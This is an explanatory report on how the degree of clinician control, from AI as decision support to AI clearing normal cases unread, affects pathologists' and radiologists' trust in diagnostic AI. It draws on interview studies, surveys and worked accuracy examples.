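# How the Degree of Clinician Control Affects Trust in AI Diagnostic Tools

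## What do in-the-loop and on-the-loop mean in diagnosis?

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools for diagnosis are computer programs that analyse medical images, such as X-rays or scanned tissue slides, and produce a finding, which may be a cell count, a suspicious area or a verdict of "probably normal". Most are neural networks trained on large collections of images. Hospitals use them, or are trying them out, in radiology, breast and cervical screening, eye clinics that look for damage from diabetes, and pathology, the specialty that diagnoses disease from tissue and cells.

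In an arrangement usually called "human-in-the-loop", an AI tool gives advice on a case that a clinician will read and decide anyway. In one usually called "human-on-the-loop", the tool acts on cases before a clinician has seen them, for example by filing the normal ones, while clinicians supervise. A clinician who trusts a tool under one arrangement may not want it under the other.

These terms come from outside medicine. *Let Me Take Over* (2021) suggests that "loop" may come from control theory, where it describes a system that keeps measuring itself and adjusting towards a target. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) note that the term has long been used in the debate about autonomous weapons, where a human's place in the loop bears on whether the use of force is lawful. In 2019 the European Union's expert group on AI included "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop"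 in its ethics guidelines, and added "human-in-command". *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains this third term as humans keeping ultimate authority over a system, however autonomous it is.

### From specimen to report

A doctor takes a biopsy and sends it to the laboratory, where staff examine the tissue by eye, process it, cut thin sections, and mount and stain them on glass slides. In a digital laboratory, a scanner then turns each slide into a high-resolution "whole-slide image". El-Khoury and Zaatari (2025), in *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, treat these images as the precondition for any use of AI. A pathologist looks at the slides under a microscope or on a screen, considers them alongside the patient's clinical data, orders further stains if the picture is unclear, and signs a report, a step called sign-out. Some departments require a check before sign-out. In the laboratory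 described in *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* (2025), a second gynaecological pathologist must review every high-grade diagnosis that a routine reader makes. Radiology takes fewer steps because its images are digital from the start.

AI can enter at almost any point after the scan. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists programs that flag blurred areas and folded tissue before sign-out, find small tumour deposits in lymph nodes, or move likely positives to the top of the queue. El-Khoury and Zaatari discuss Paige Prostate Detect, which helps pathologists find prostate cancer and was the first AI pathology tool to get clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. They also discuss MSIntuit CRC, which picks out bowel cancers that may have a particular genetic instability so that the laboratory can send them for confirmatory tests.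 A hospital can also run a tool in the background, logging its outputs without showing them to anyone who treats patients. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call this silent deployment. It tests the tool on local patients without changing any decisions.

### Three models of the pathologist and the machine

In *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, King, Wright and colleagues (2023) searched 101 documents for theories about when pathologists adopt AI. They classified the possible arrangements between pathologists and AI using a typology from Allen's 2019 article on regulating AI in pathology.

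A pathologist is *in the loop* when she makes the diagnosis herself with help from AI. She is *on the loop* when AI makes some decisions independently. The AI might first screen out benign or normal tissue and later handle more conditions, until the pathologist reads only unusual or ambiguous cases and checks that the AI's other decisions are sound. She is *out of the loop* when AI works autonomously, at least for certain tasks. Some writers whose work King and colleagues reviewed expect these models to arrive one after another, in the short, medium and long term, although the general view in that literature is that humans will always have some part in diagnosis. Poursoltan and colleagues reject a fixed sequence and write that, for many applications, keeping a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement permanently.

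The roles in the typology can be hard to tell apart in a busy department. Baum and Laux offer a sharper test, which is whether a result would come out if the human did nothing. If it would not, the human is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it would, but the human can still prevent or change it, the human is a "switch" and is on the loop. They illustrate the difference with a well-known ten-step scale of automation. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At step six, it gives the human a limited time to object before going ahead. This is only one step further on the scale, but it changes the kind of role the human has, from gate to switch.

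Baum and Laux's definition of "in the loop" is too broad for diagnosis in one respect. Suppose a pathologist signs a batch of reports for cases the AI classed as negative, without opening the slides. She is in the loop by their definition because no report leaves the laboratory until she signs it, but a patient who hears that "a pathologist is in the loop" will assume that a pathologist has looked at the slides. Baum and Laux acknowledge this problem and add that a person who rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and that good supervision from outside the loop may protect people better.

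Stricter definitions fit medicine better. Human-in-the-loop means that a clinician reads every case and makes the diagnosis, using the AI to inform that decision. Human-on-the-loop means that the AI decides some cases itself, while clinicians supervise and can step in but do not read every case. Human-out-of-the-loop means that the AI decides and no clinician routinely supervises it.

Published usage is looser than this. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) describes an eye-screening arrangement as preserving a "human-in-the-loop safeguard", even though images that the AI classes as clearly negative may skip human grading altogether. *AI and Human Oversight* ties on-the-loop supervision to low-risk systems, which would exclude most cancer diagnosis, yet the standard example of it in pathology is screening out benign tissue. The human in the loop may also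 lack specialist training. In the "pathologist-free" workflow that El-Khoury and Zaatari imagine for the longer term, the doctor who ordered the biopsy questions an AI program about the slides and finalises the diagnosis, despite having no training in reading slides.

### Five things the labels run together

Much of the confusion over these labels goes away if one instead asks who decides, whether a clinician reads every case, who looks at the case first, whether the clinician can overrule the tool or switch it off, and who signs the report. A hospital can change one of these without changing the others.

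*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization's principle of human autonomy requires humans to make the final decision. In radiology, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026), this usually means that a radiologist reviews and edits the AI's output before it enters the patient's record.

Reading a case is partly a matter of degree. A program that marks regions of interest can save time only if the pathologist looks less closely at the rest. King and colleagues explain that such a tool would help by letting a pathologist who is confident it has found all the relevant regions look at fewer slides and at less of each one. She would still have read the case, but some of the tissue may not have been seen by anyone.

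How well a clinician's own opinion serves as a check on the AI depends partly on whether they examine the case before seeing its result. A pathologist who studies the slide first has a view to compare with the AI's result, but one who opens the slide with the suspicious areas already coloured in may never form a separate view. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment independently, and they note that two people with the same formal power over a decision can differ completely on this. The order depends partly on software settings. Call-up AI runs only when the clinician asks for it, while automatic AI runs on every case. The order also matters for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when one's own evidence should overrule it.

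The power to intervene usually belongs to several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from diagnostic radiology. The radiologist can override a single output and change the tool's draft report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many errors. The clinical lead can suspend the tool, and a governance committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients. A radiologist who can overrule the tool on any image may therefore still have no power over whether the department uses it.

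A clinician who signs a diagnosis has normally read the case, so few people have needed to treat signing and reading separately. AI makes it possible to sign without reading, as with the batch of unopened slides.

A decision-support tool measures, marks or suggests something about a case that a clinician will decide. It may quantify features (such as the number of dividing cells or the share of cells that take up a stain), mark regions, or act as a second reader, which is a person or tool that checks a case after a first clinician has read it. A triage tool changes the order of cases or the number of readers, but a clinician still reads every case. A screening tool processes cases before a clinician does and selects the ones a clinician needs to read. The name does not refer to screening programmes, which test healthy people, although such programmes are an obvious place to use one. A cleared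 case is one that the tool files as normal or benign and that no clinician reads.

| Use of AI | Who decides | Does a clinician read every case? | Who looks first | Can the clinician overrule it? | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantification | Clinician | Yes | Either | Yes, case by case | Clinician |
| Region marking | Clinician | Yes, though perhaps not all the tissue | Usually the AI | Yes, case by case | Clinician |
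| Second reading | Clinician | Yes | Clinician | Yes, case by case | Clinician |
| Triage | Clinician on the diagnosis, AI on the queue or the number of readers | Yes | AI | Yes on the diagnosis; the wait has already happened | Clinician |
| Clearing of normals | AI for cleared cases, clinician for the rest | No | AI | Only by changing the tool's settings, suspending it or recalling cases | Clinician for the cases she reads; unsettled for cleared ones |

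In every row but the last, a clinician reads each case, and a small change can move a tool into that last row. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of thirteen publications on double reading, finds AI used as an independent second reader, as an annotator of images that humans judge, and as a triage system that determines how many humans, if any, will read the examination. Software that reduces the number of readers from two to one is doing triage, but it becomes a screening tool if the remaining reader is removed, even though it gives the same image the same score.

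The phrase "on the loop" can also mislead when an AI clears cases. Suppose a laboratory's AI files normal biopsies, and its pathologists re-read one in twenty of them every Friday. The pathologists can see whether errors are increasing, tighten the settings or shut the tool down. They are on the loop for the cleared cases as a group, and their supervision may be excellent, but no pathologist has checked the reports of the other nineteen patients in every twenty. Baum and Laux call this kind of oversight asynchronous because it corrects the process and shapes later decisions but cannot make a human part of a decision already taken. If the laboratory instead held every report until a pathologist reviewed it on Friday, a human could still change each result before it took effect.

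Some supervision happens before there are any cases to review. A head of department can set the score below which the tool may file a biopsy, or bar it from certain kinds of tissue. These limits give her real power over what the tool can do to patients she will never hear of, though setting them is very different from examining a biopsy under a microscope. Baum and Laux count setting such limits as control too, provided that she can revise them in light of the results.

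### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Researchers who ask how clinicians respond to all this measure several different things, often under the one name of trust.

Trust, strictly, is a clinician's willingness to depend on the tool's output when an error would do harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, similarly describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Of the 140 studies in that review, 57 measured trust explicitly, 41 of them by self-report. Researchers also observe behaviour and, more rarely, take physiological readings. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes eye-tracking in radiology as fairly mature, since where and how long a radiologist searches an image indirectly indicates how much of the search she leaves to the machine.

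Acceptance is willingness to have the tool used in practice, whatever one thinks of a single output. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they would use a tool, whether they would let their department buy it, or which of two arrangements they would prefer. People can accept a tool without trusting it. A pathologist may accept a tool she thinks is mediocre because she reads every slide anyway and can ignore its output. If the tool clears cases without her reading the slides, she can't accept it without also trusting it. Asking pathologists only whether they "welcome AI" doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

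Reliance is how often clinicians follow the tool, rightly or wrongly. The simplest measure is agreement between the clinician's final answer and the tool's, but it is a poor one. As Poursoltan and colleagues point out, close agreement may reflect sensible use of a good tool or uncritical use of a bad one. Better experiments record the clinician's answer before and after the advice, as Küper and colleagues (2025) did with dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. When the dermatologists had been wrong and the AI was right, they took the correct advice 10% of the time (139 of 1,384). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 85.6% of the time (487 of 569). They therefore rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, which a single figure for agreement would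 not have shown.

People's stated trust only loosely predicts their behaviour. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale* (2026) reports that, among 146 participants whose first decision differed from the AI's recommendation, scores on its trust questions correlated with following the advice at r = 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. The correlation was weaker, at 0.24, for the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, an older and widely used questionnaire. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

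A further difficulty is specific to screening tools. Agreement requires two opinions on the same case, but the clinician has none on a case the tool has cleared, so relying on the tool means leaving it switched on. When AI acts before human review, Poursoltan and colleagues therefore look instead at which cases the system passed to staff, what later review found, and whether anyone caught errors in time to correct them. Results from experiments that count how often doctors follow advice thus apply directly only to clinicians in the loop, and extending them to clinicians on the loop requires further argument.

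### The same tool used in two ways

Two standard measures of accuracy help to show how much depends on reading every case. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that test negative. For a cleared case, the figure that matters most is the chance that a negative result is wrong, which depends on both measures and on how common the disease is among the cases that come in.

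In a hypothetical example, a laboratory uses an AI tool with 99% sensitivity and 70% specificity on 1,000 biopsies, 300 of which contain cancer. The tool flags 297 of the cancers and misses 3. Of the 700 biopsies without cancer, it correctly calls 490 negative and raises a false alarm on 210.

When the tool is used as decision support, pathologists still read all 1,000 biopsies, so they may catch the 3 cancers that the tool missed. Some authors in King and colleagues' review expect AI and humans together to do better than either alone, because their errors are not strongly correlated. The benefit shrinks if pathologists start to look less carefully at biopsies the tool has called negative.

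When the same program is used as a screening tool, it clears 493 biopsies, made up of 490 true negatives and 3 missed cancers. Pathologists read only the remaining 507, which cuts their workload by almost half. They would not normally review the cleared biopsies, about one in 164 of which (0.6%) has cancer.

If only 10 of 1,000 biopsies contain cancer, the same tool flags 9.9 of the 10 cancers on average and misses 0.1. It clears about 693 biopsies, of which 0.014%, or roughly one in 6,900, contain cancer. The software is unchanged, but the risk in a cleared case has fallen by a factor of more than forty because there was less cancer to miss.

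| Illustrative figures per 1,000 biopsies | 300 with cancer | 10 with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists read, with decision support | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pathologists read, with a screening tool | 507 | about 307 |
| Cleared | 493 | about 693 |
| Cancers among the cleared | 3 (0.6%) | 0.1 (0.014%) |

The example also explains why designers of screening tools accept so many false alarms. A pathologist reads every flagged case and can correct a false alarm in a few minutes, but nobody is in a position to correct a false negative. King and colleagues report an argument by Campanella and co-authors that AI in a specialist cancer centre should aim for 100% sensitivity with a tolerable rate of false positives, because a team of experts with access to extra stains hardly needs help with accuracy and would benefit from having less to read. Developers can increase a tool's sensitivity by lowering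 the score at which it flags a case, but this reduces its specificity.

Pathologists miss some cancers too, so three missed cancers are not necessarily three more than before. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reports an average sensitivity of 97.8% for AI and a range of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, depending on their experience and the kind of disease. The AI tools could have filed an average of 42.3% of X-rays on their own, but the share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, largely because the studies included different patients. A hospital therefore has to try a tool on its own patients to know how it would perform there.

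*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy, and Digital Pathology* (2026) cites a classifier for bowel polyps that sent 98.9% of those with high-grade changes or cancer to specialist review and marked 83% of the normal or low-grade ones as not needing priority. If a pathologist reviews the low-priority polyps a few days later, this is triage, and the 1.1% of dangerous polyps that the classifier ranked too low are delayed. If no pathologist ever reviews them, the classifier has in effect cleared all the low-priority polyps, including the dangerous ones.

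## What do pathologists say about AI that aids them and AI that screens for them?

Pathologists' willingness to let an AI tool read cases in their place depends on more than its error rate. In *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, King, Williams and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 consultant pathologists and 5 trainees about what would lead them to take up AI, including AI that screens out negative cases. They worked in five National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, in the north of England. Nine of the consultants were generalists, who report many kinds of tissue, and eleven specialised in areas such as breast, skin or kidney disease. The interviews lasted 56 minutes on average.

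The study was "realist", meaning that the team examined whether a new tool would work, for whom, in what circumstances and why. Realist researchers write their theories as "context-mechanism-outcome configurations", which describe how people in a particular setting respond to something new and what results. The team took four such theories from its earlier review of 101 documents, asked the pathologists whether the theories matched their experience, and revised the theories based on the answers.

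| Job for the AI | What the team expected from the literature | What it concluded after the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and measuring | Pathologists trust the output and use it, which saves time and improves accuracy | Much the same, once pathologists see a benefit for patients and know what the tool can do |
| Marking regions of interest | Pathologists look at less tissue, which saves time | Pathologists read the slide first and then check the marks, which improves accuracy, but only in some subspecialties |
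| Second opinions in small, non-specialist departments | Pathologists accept the opinion, which improves accuracy | Help with grading tumours would improve accuracy more |
| Screening out negatives for specialist teams | Teams have fewer cases to read | Teams have fewer cases to read, in national cancer screening programmes and with clear guidance on liability |

### Counting, marking and screening out

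Using AI to count cells raised no trust problem. A tool that counts dividing cells gives the pathologist one number to consider alongside everything else she sees on the slide, and she can count a few fields herself if the number looks wrong.

Interviewees also generally welcomed tools that mark suspicious regions. Those with reservations worried less about the software than about pathologists, who might study the marked areas, skim the rest, and miss something small but important. Some therefore wanted to read the slide first without the AI and then use the tool as a second reader.

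A pathologist who prefers to read the whole slide before going through the AI's marks does not save the time that the team had expected, though she may catch something she missed. Interviewees thought this second look would help more with prostate tissue, because tumours there often lack the clear edges that usually make them easy to spot in breast and kidney tissue.

Trust became an issue with tools that screen out negatives. Interviewees agreed that such a tool could cut the workload considerably, but they would need to be confident that it was at least as good as a pathologist before accepting it. The team's revised theories set that standard only for screening out. For counting and grading, pathologists need only see the benefit and understand what the tool can do. This distinction is reasonable, since pathologists can't correct a decision on a case they never open. Interviewees also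 worried about liability, and expected that pathologists would re-read cleared cases if their names were going on the reports.

King and colleagues link the change in attitude to the pathologist's move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Their interviews support this but can't show that control was the only reason, because the tasks also differed in difficulty. Counting cells is simpler than making a diagnosis and easier to check, so an interviewee who was relaxed about AI counting cells may have been responding to either difference.

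Interviewees were more willing to accept a tool that screens out negatives in national cancer screening programmes than elsewhere, even though it would take just as much control away from the pathologist, because they considered the task less complex. One of them gave the example of cervical screening, where a few centres handle large numbers of one type of sample, prepare them in a tightly standardised way and choose between about nine possible results. The same interviewee said that diagnosis depends entirely on clinical context and doubted that anyone could teach a machine to interpret it. These two opinions are consistent if context matters little in cervical screening. Having a simple, uniform task seems to have made up for some of the lost control. Screening programmes also test mostly healthy people, so fewer of the cleared cases would contain cancer.

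### Call-up AI and automatic AI

The pathologists interviewed widely preferred AI they could call up when needed. They wanted to stay in charge and have help available, and several expected to need it only for particular tasks or difficult cases. One would consult it about a puzzling kidney tumour after narrowing down the possibilities.

They also doubted that a tool running on every case would take proper account of the circumstances. A pathologist knows the patient's age, history and current treatment, and can see when a stain has gone wrong or a sample is inadequate. One interviewee wondered whether the AI, given a slide with only part of a lymph node, would call it negative simply because there was nothing in it to find.

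Even so, most interviewees were willing to use automatic AI in at least some contexts because it would be more efficient. They suggested that it could screen out normal biopsies, order extra stains before the pathologist opened the case, count cells, or look for features the pathologist had missed. Only screening out normal biopsies would take cases away from the pathologist. Someone who is happy for AI to run automatically on every slide may still want to read every slide herself, so acceptance of automatic AI is weak evidence that pathologists would accept working on the loop.

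Many interviewees wanted to start by running the AI only when they chose to, then have it run automatically after a thorough evaluation. This would let them learn a tool's weaknesses on cases they were reading anyway. But starting this way would not show them the main benefit of a screening tool, because a pathologist who opens a case to decide whether to run the AI has already started reading it.

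King and colleagues recommend letting each pathologist choose which kinds of AI help to receive and when. Such personal settings suit decision support but would be awkward for a screening tool, because whether anyone read a patient's biopsy would depend on which pathologist it was assigned to.

Interviewees also wanted control over adoption, and many thought the push for AI had to come from within the department. One imagined a department bringing in AI to triage cervical specimens after losing two gynaecological pathologists to leave for a year. By contrast, this interviewee said, a "blanket introduction from on high" would make people suspicious. Interviewees still wanted hospitals and national bodies to help with money, training and validation.

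### Specialists and generalists

The same screening tool could help some pathologists and burden others. Specialists in a national screening programme would have fewer negative cases to read. The generalists feared that AI would take most of the simple cases and leave them with only the difficult ones, making their work more intense. They might therefore not want such a tool even if they trusted it completely.

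In a short review, *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology*, Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues (2024) also warn that pathologists may gradually become less familiar with common cases if AI handles all of them. This would be a particular problem on the loop, where those same pathologists have to notice when the AI gets a common case wrong.

Generalists saw more use for help with grading, which means judging how aggressive a tumour looks. They apply many sets of grading rules, and in a district hospital they may see only a few tumours of each kind. They thought a grading tool would let them handle a wider range of work more accurately. One interviewee pointed out that new technology and money usually reach teaching hospitals first, even though district hospitals might need this kind of tool more.

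King and colleagues acknowledge that these were all predictions by people who had never used AI in their work. Only one of the five trusts had the equipment for digital pathology, and only four of the consultants reported cases from digital images. The study also used a convenience sample of trusts that had joined a partnership to introduce digital pathology and develop AI. The paper attributes most opinions to "some", "several" or a majority of interviewees, so it shows the reasons pathologists gave more clearly than how common each reason was.

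### Earlier studies in the Netherlands and Los Angeles

Dutch pathologists expressed similar views at about the same time. In a 2022 interview study by Drogt and co-authors, which King and colleagues summarise, they were cautiously positive about AI. They expected it to help with simple, routine or repetitive tasks but thought some subspecialties would have no use for it.

*The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine* (Drogt, 2024) reports on interviews with 7 pathologists and 10 radiologists at a university hospital in Utrecht, held between June 2020 and December 2021. Unlike the English interviewees, they worked in departments that already had some AI. The pathologists had a program for counting dividing cells, and its early success made them cautiously optimistic about using AI for other simple tasks. Some thought it was only a matter of time before AI could do complex ones. The pathologists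 also knew they were unusually well placed, with computer scientists on hand to fix problems and enthusiastic colleagues who understood the technology.

The radiologists' reference point was a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. It was very accurate, but they still had to verify its results, and some found its alerts disruptive. Drogt considers the risk to patients low because a radiologist always checks these scans, and adds that the program helps only if radiologists trust it a great deal. With decision support in general, checking the results protects the patient but uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

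Drogt's list of tools also shows that clinicians who keep the decision cannot always check the AI. It rates counting, grading and a first look through lymph nodes as low risk because a pathologist can check the results by hand. It rates tools that predict a cancer patient's prognosis or best treatment as high risk because their results are hard to check. A pathologist might read every slide and sign every report and still have no way to tell whether such a prediction was right.

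One radiology tool on the list does more than decision support usually does. It estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, and the radiologist checks only that the software has outlined the joints correctly. Drogt rates this tool as high risk too, but the hospital was already using it. Clinicians there had handed over one narrow task, a measurement that produces a single number.

*Supporting Diagnosis of Pathologists with Human-AI Collaboration*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), reports a field study of pathologists' daily work and their attitudes to AI with different levels of automation. It also describes the design of new tools. The thesis gives limited controllability as one reason why AI that does well in the laboratory is hard to bring into practice.

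xPath, one of the tools in the thesis, suggests a grade for meningioma, a type of brain tumour. As Gu, Liang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath*, the pathologist first sees the AI's suggested diagnosis. She can then open the score for each criterion behind it, list the findings that produced that score, and view each finding in its place on the slide. If she disagrees with the evidence, she can correct it and so change the suggested diagnosis.

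Some of the English interviewees wanted the opposite order, but the twelve professionals at three medical centres who tried xPath all preferred it to an ordinary slide viewer, nine of them "totally". They also said they would be more likely to use it in future. They reached the correct diagnosis in 17 of 20 cases with xPath and in 7 of 12 with the viewer, though with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

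The result suggests that pathologists may not mind seeing the AI's answer first if they can trace and correct the reasons for it. The evidence is limited because eight of the twelve participants were still residents and the study compared xPath only with having no AI. No participant tried reading the slide first and then consulting the tool. Participants also made the final diagnosis in every case, so they were enthusiastic about a tool that did more of the work under their control.

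### Pathologists who have used AI on patients' biopsies

Newer studies replace some of these predictions with experience. In Articulate Pro, a study at three English teaching hospitals, specialist pathologists used the Paige Prostate system to help them report biopsies. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them reported with AI. The hospitals first introduced the tool as a second reader, so pathologists completed and locked a diagnosis before they saw the AI's results. Later, they could look at the results at any time. A pathologist read every case throughout the study.

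Using the AI as a second reader led pathologists to change their reports in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected treatment. This fits the English interviewees' expectation that a second reader would improve accuracy. It was also slow, and one hospital managed only 11 cases this way because the study required so much data entry and a further review of many disagreements. When pathologists could consult the AI freely, one hospital completed its reports about 30 hours sooner than before it had the AI, while the other two had no statistically significant change in reporting time.

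Pathologists who want AI as a second reader so that they can form their own view first may still be influenced by knowing that the AI will check the case. In one case, a pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a special stain to make sure. The pathologist instead recorded the case as benign, expecting the AI to flag the area and support the request for a stain. It did, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. The AI appeared to have caught a missed cancer, but the pathologist had seen the area and might well have ordered the stain if no AI check had been coming.

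Eight of the eleven pathologists answered a survey at the end of the study, after working with the AI. All eight were confident in using it and would use it if it were available, seven for every case and one for most cases. In the English interviews of 2022, by contrast, several pathologists expected to call up AI only occasionally. The eight were experienced specialists with an interest in AI who had chosen to take part, so their answers do not show what a typical department would want.

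Some of the earlier worries remained. Three of the eight pathologists were concerned that the AI might influence their grading of tumours, three were not, and two were neutral. They were also more comfortable with the AI detecting cancer than grading it. Six said its grades matched their own in most cases. During the second-reader stage, the AI and the pathologist gave the same grade to 117 of 183 cancers at one hospital and 50 of 98 at another.

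The pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis, when the AI had flagged nothing, as the tool's most useful function. All eight agreed that in most cases they were confident a biopsy without flags would turn out to be benign or to have, at most, abnormal cells short of cancer. A screening tool would act on this same absence of flags.

The results partly support that confidence. Across the second-reader stage and the later stage, the AI found nothing suspicious in 174 cases, but the final reports disagreed in 17 of them. Two were cancers, and the other fifteen were "atypical small acinar proliferation", a label for small areas that look suspicious but do not allow a firm diagnosis. Pathologists often disagree about this label, and the developers had not trained the AI to recognise it as a separate category, but patients who receive it may need further monitoring. If the hospitals had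 used the tool to clear cases, it would have missed a finding that a pathologist thought worth reporting in about one cleared patient in ten, and a cancer in about one in 87. These figures depend on final reports by pathologists who had seen the AI's results, so they could leave out cancers that both the AI and the pathologists missed.

Someone who trusts a negative AI result they are about to check may not trust one that nobody checks. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* (2025), a survey about prostate biopsies, respondents were less comfortable with a benign diagnosis from AI alone than with AI used under a pathologist's responsibility.

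The pathologists in Articulate Pro also seem to have relied on the AI more than they realised. Only one of the eight thought it might reduce requests for special stains, and six were neutral. But the share of cases with such a request fell from 38.9% to 24.1% at one hospital, from 25.7% to 14.0% at another and from 40.0% to 20.7% at the third. Browning and colleagues think this is probably because the AI made pathologists more certain in doubtful cases. The figures compare periods before and after the AI was introduced, and some of the pathologists at the third hospital had changed, but requests fell at all three hospitals.

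A laboratory in Antwerp saw a similar change in its first year of using AI on prostate biopsies. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average number of special stains per case fell by about a quarter compared with the same months a year earlier, from 2.98 to 2.26 in the first three months and from 2.89 to 2.13 over the rest of the year. Reports took about 7 hours longer at first and then about 9 hours less. The authors attribute the early delay partly to learning, although the laboratory also had more prostate specialists on site in the first months of the earlier year.

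The English interviewees had asked for a chance to get to know the tool, and the Antwerp pathologists were given one. The laboratory showed them their own reports next to the AI's rating of how likely cancer was, and they said this made them more confident that they understood the tool. The pathologist kept the final say on every case. Deman and colleagues had tested the tool on only 20 of the laboratory's past cases before introducing it. They considered this acceptable because a pathologist would always see the unaltered slide, and they write that a tool with an active part in decisions would need stricter validation.

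Pathologists in a larger survey in China were less enthusiastic about their experience with AI. *A quantitative study of pathologists' perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 224 pathologists in August 2024, 85 of whom had used AI for diagnosis. Of these users, 97.6% found it helpful, but 57.6% had come across inaccurate diagnoses and over 90% checked its results.

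Users of AI had more positive attitudes towards it than non-users (an average of 3.55 against 3.15 on a five-point scale), but their intention to use it in future was almost the same (4.02 against 3.93). After adjusting for knowledge, attitudes and other differences, Ye and colleagues found that non-users had about 2.5 times the odds of users of being willing to use AI (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.6). One possible explanation is that people who have seen a tool make mistakes are more cautious about saying they will use it. The adjustment may also exaggerate the difference, because using AI may increase willingness by improving attitudes, and comparing users and non-users with equal attitudes leaves out that effect. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

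Non-users had their own reasons for hesitating. Of the 98 respondents who were unsure whether to trust AI, 70 cited a lack of personal experience and uncertainty about its accuracy. Trying a tool might settle some of their doubts, for or against trusting AI. Across the whole sample, 79.5% thought that AI should support pathologists' decisions rather than replace them, and fewer than half considered accurate screening one of its advantages.

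## How far does acceptance fall when no clinician checks the result?

The interviews with English pathologists don't show how many clinicians would stop supporting an AI tool if nobody checked its results. One way to measure this is to ask the same people about the same kind of tool both with and without a human check.

In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians about using AI for prostate biopsies at a large teaching hospital. All nine who replied would be comfortable with AI assistance if a pathologist kept responsibility for the final report. Five would be comfortable with AI calling a biopsy benign without a pathologist checking.

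### Nine people who receive biopsy reports

None of the nine was a pathologist. The survey went to 29 oncologists, radiologists, urologists and specialist nurses who look after men with known or suspected prostate cancer. Respondents were not asked for their roles, because the answer could have identified them in such a small group. These clinicians act on biopsy reports that someone else writes, so letting AI clear cases would change whose judgment they depend on without taking any reading away from them. None of them had personal experience of diagnostic AI.

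Nine answers are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval for five out of nine runs from about 21% to 86%, so anywhere from a small minority to a large majority of similar clinicians could be comfortable with an unchecked result.

A sign test measures how likely the drop is to arise by chance, using only the people whose answers changed. Since all nine agreed with the first statement, the four who did not agree with the second must all have moved in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, four changes would all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Five changes would have given 0.0625, so at least six of the nine people would have had to change their answers to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The survey could therefore have detected only a very large drop.

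Unlike the second question, the first also included a pathologist who was responsible for the report. All nine clinicians rated it important to know who held ultimate responsibility, so some of the four may have worried more about who would answer for an unchecked result than about the missing second look.

Five of the nine were also comfortable with AI replacing a second opinion from another pathologist. One might expect more people to accept this than a result with no check at all, because a pathologist would still read the case. With so few respondents, the tie may be due to chance.

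### Breast screening readers and the doctors who order mammograms

For *AI in breast screening mammography*, a larger survey, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2022) asked people who would give up some of their reading about several arrangements. In May 2020, they sent a questionnaire to accredited breast screening readers in the UK, where a third reader settles disagreements between the usual two. The 87 respondents made up about a tenth of the country's readers, and most were consultant radiologists with over ten years' experience.

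| Scenario | What happens to a mammogram | Readers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Partial replacement | One specialist and an AI examine it; another specialist decides if they disagree | Approved, and preferred to the others |
| Companion | Specialists examine it as now and can ask the AI for help | Divided |
| "Triage" | The AI clears it if it is very likely to be normal; a specialist reviews the rest | Divided |
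| Total replacement | The AI examines it and makes the final decision | Objected |

The questionnaire used "triage" for what this report calls a screening tool, where no human reads the mammograms that the AI clears. Mammogram readers did not reject triage outright, but they objected to the arrangement in which no specialist would read any mammogram.

Readers were as divided about the companion scenario as they were about AI clearing normal mammograms, even though a companion leaves every decision with the people who make it now and lets readers consult the AI when they want it. This suggests that they cared about more than control. One likely reason is that a companion saves no reading, and one respondent mentioned staff shortages as a reason to want AI. Another is that 54% thought the specialist should not see the AI's opinion, which is hard to reconcile with consulting it while reading.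 Partial replacement, by contrast, removes a large part of the work and still leaves a human reading every mammogram.

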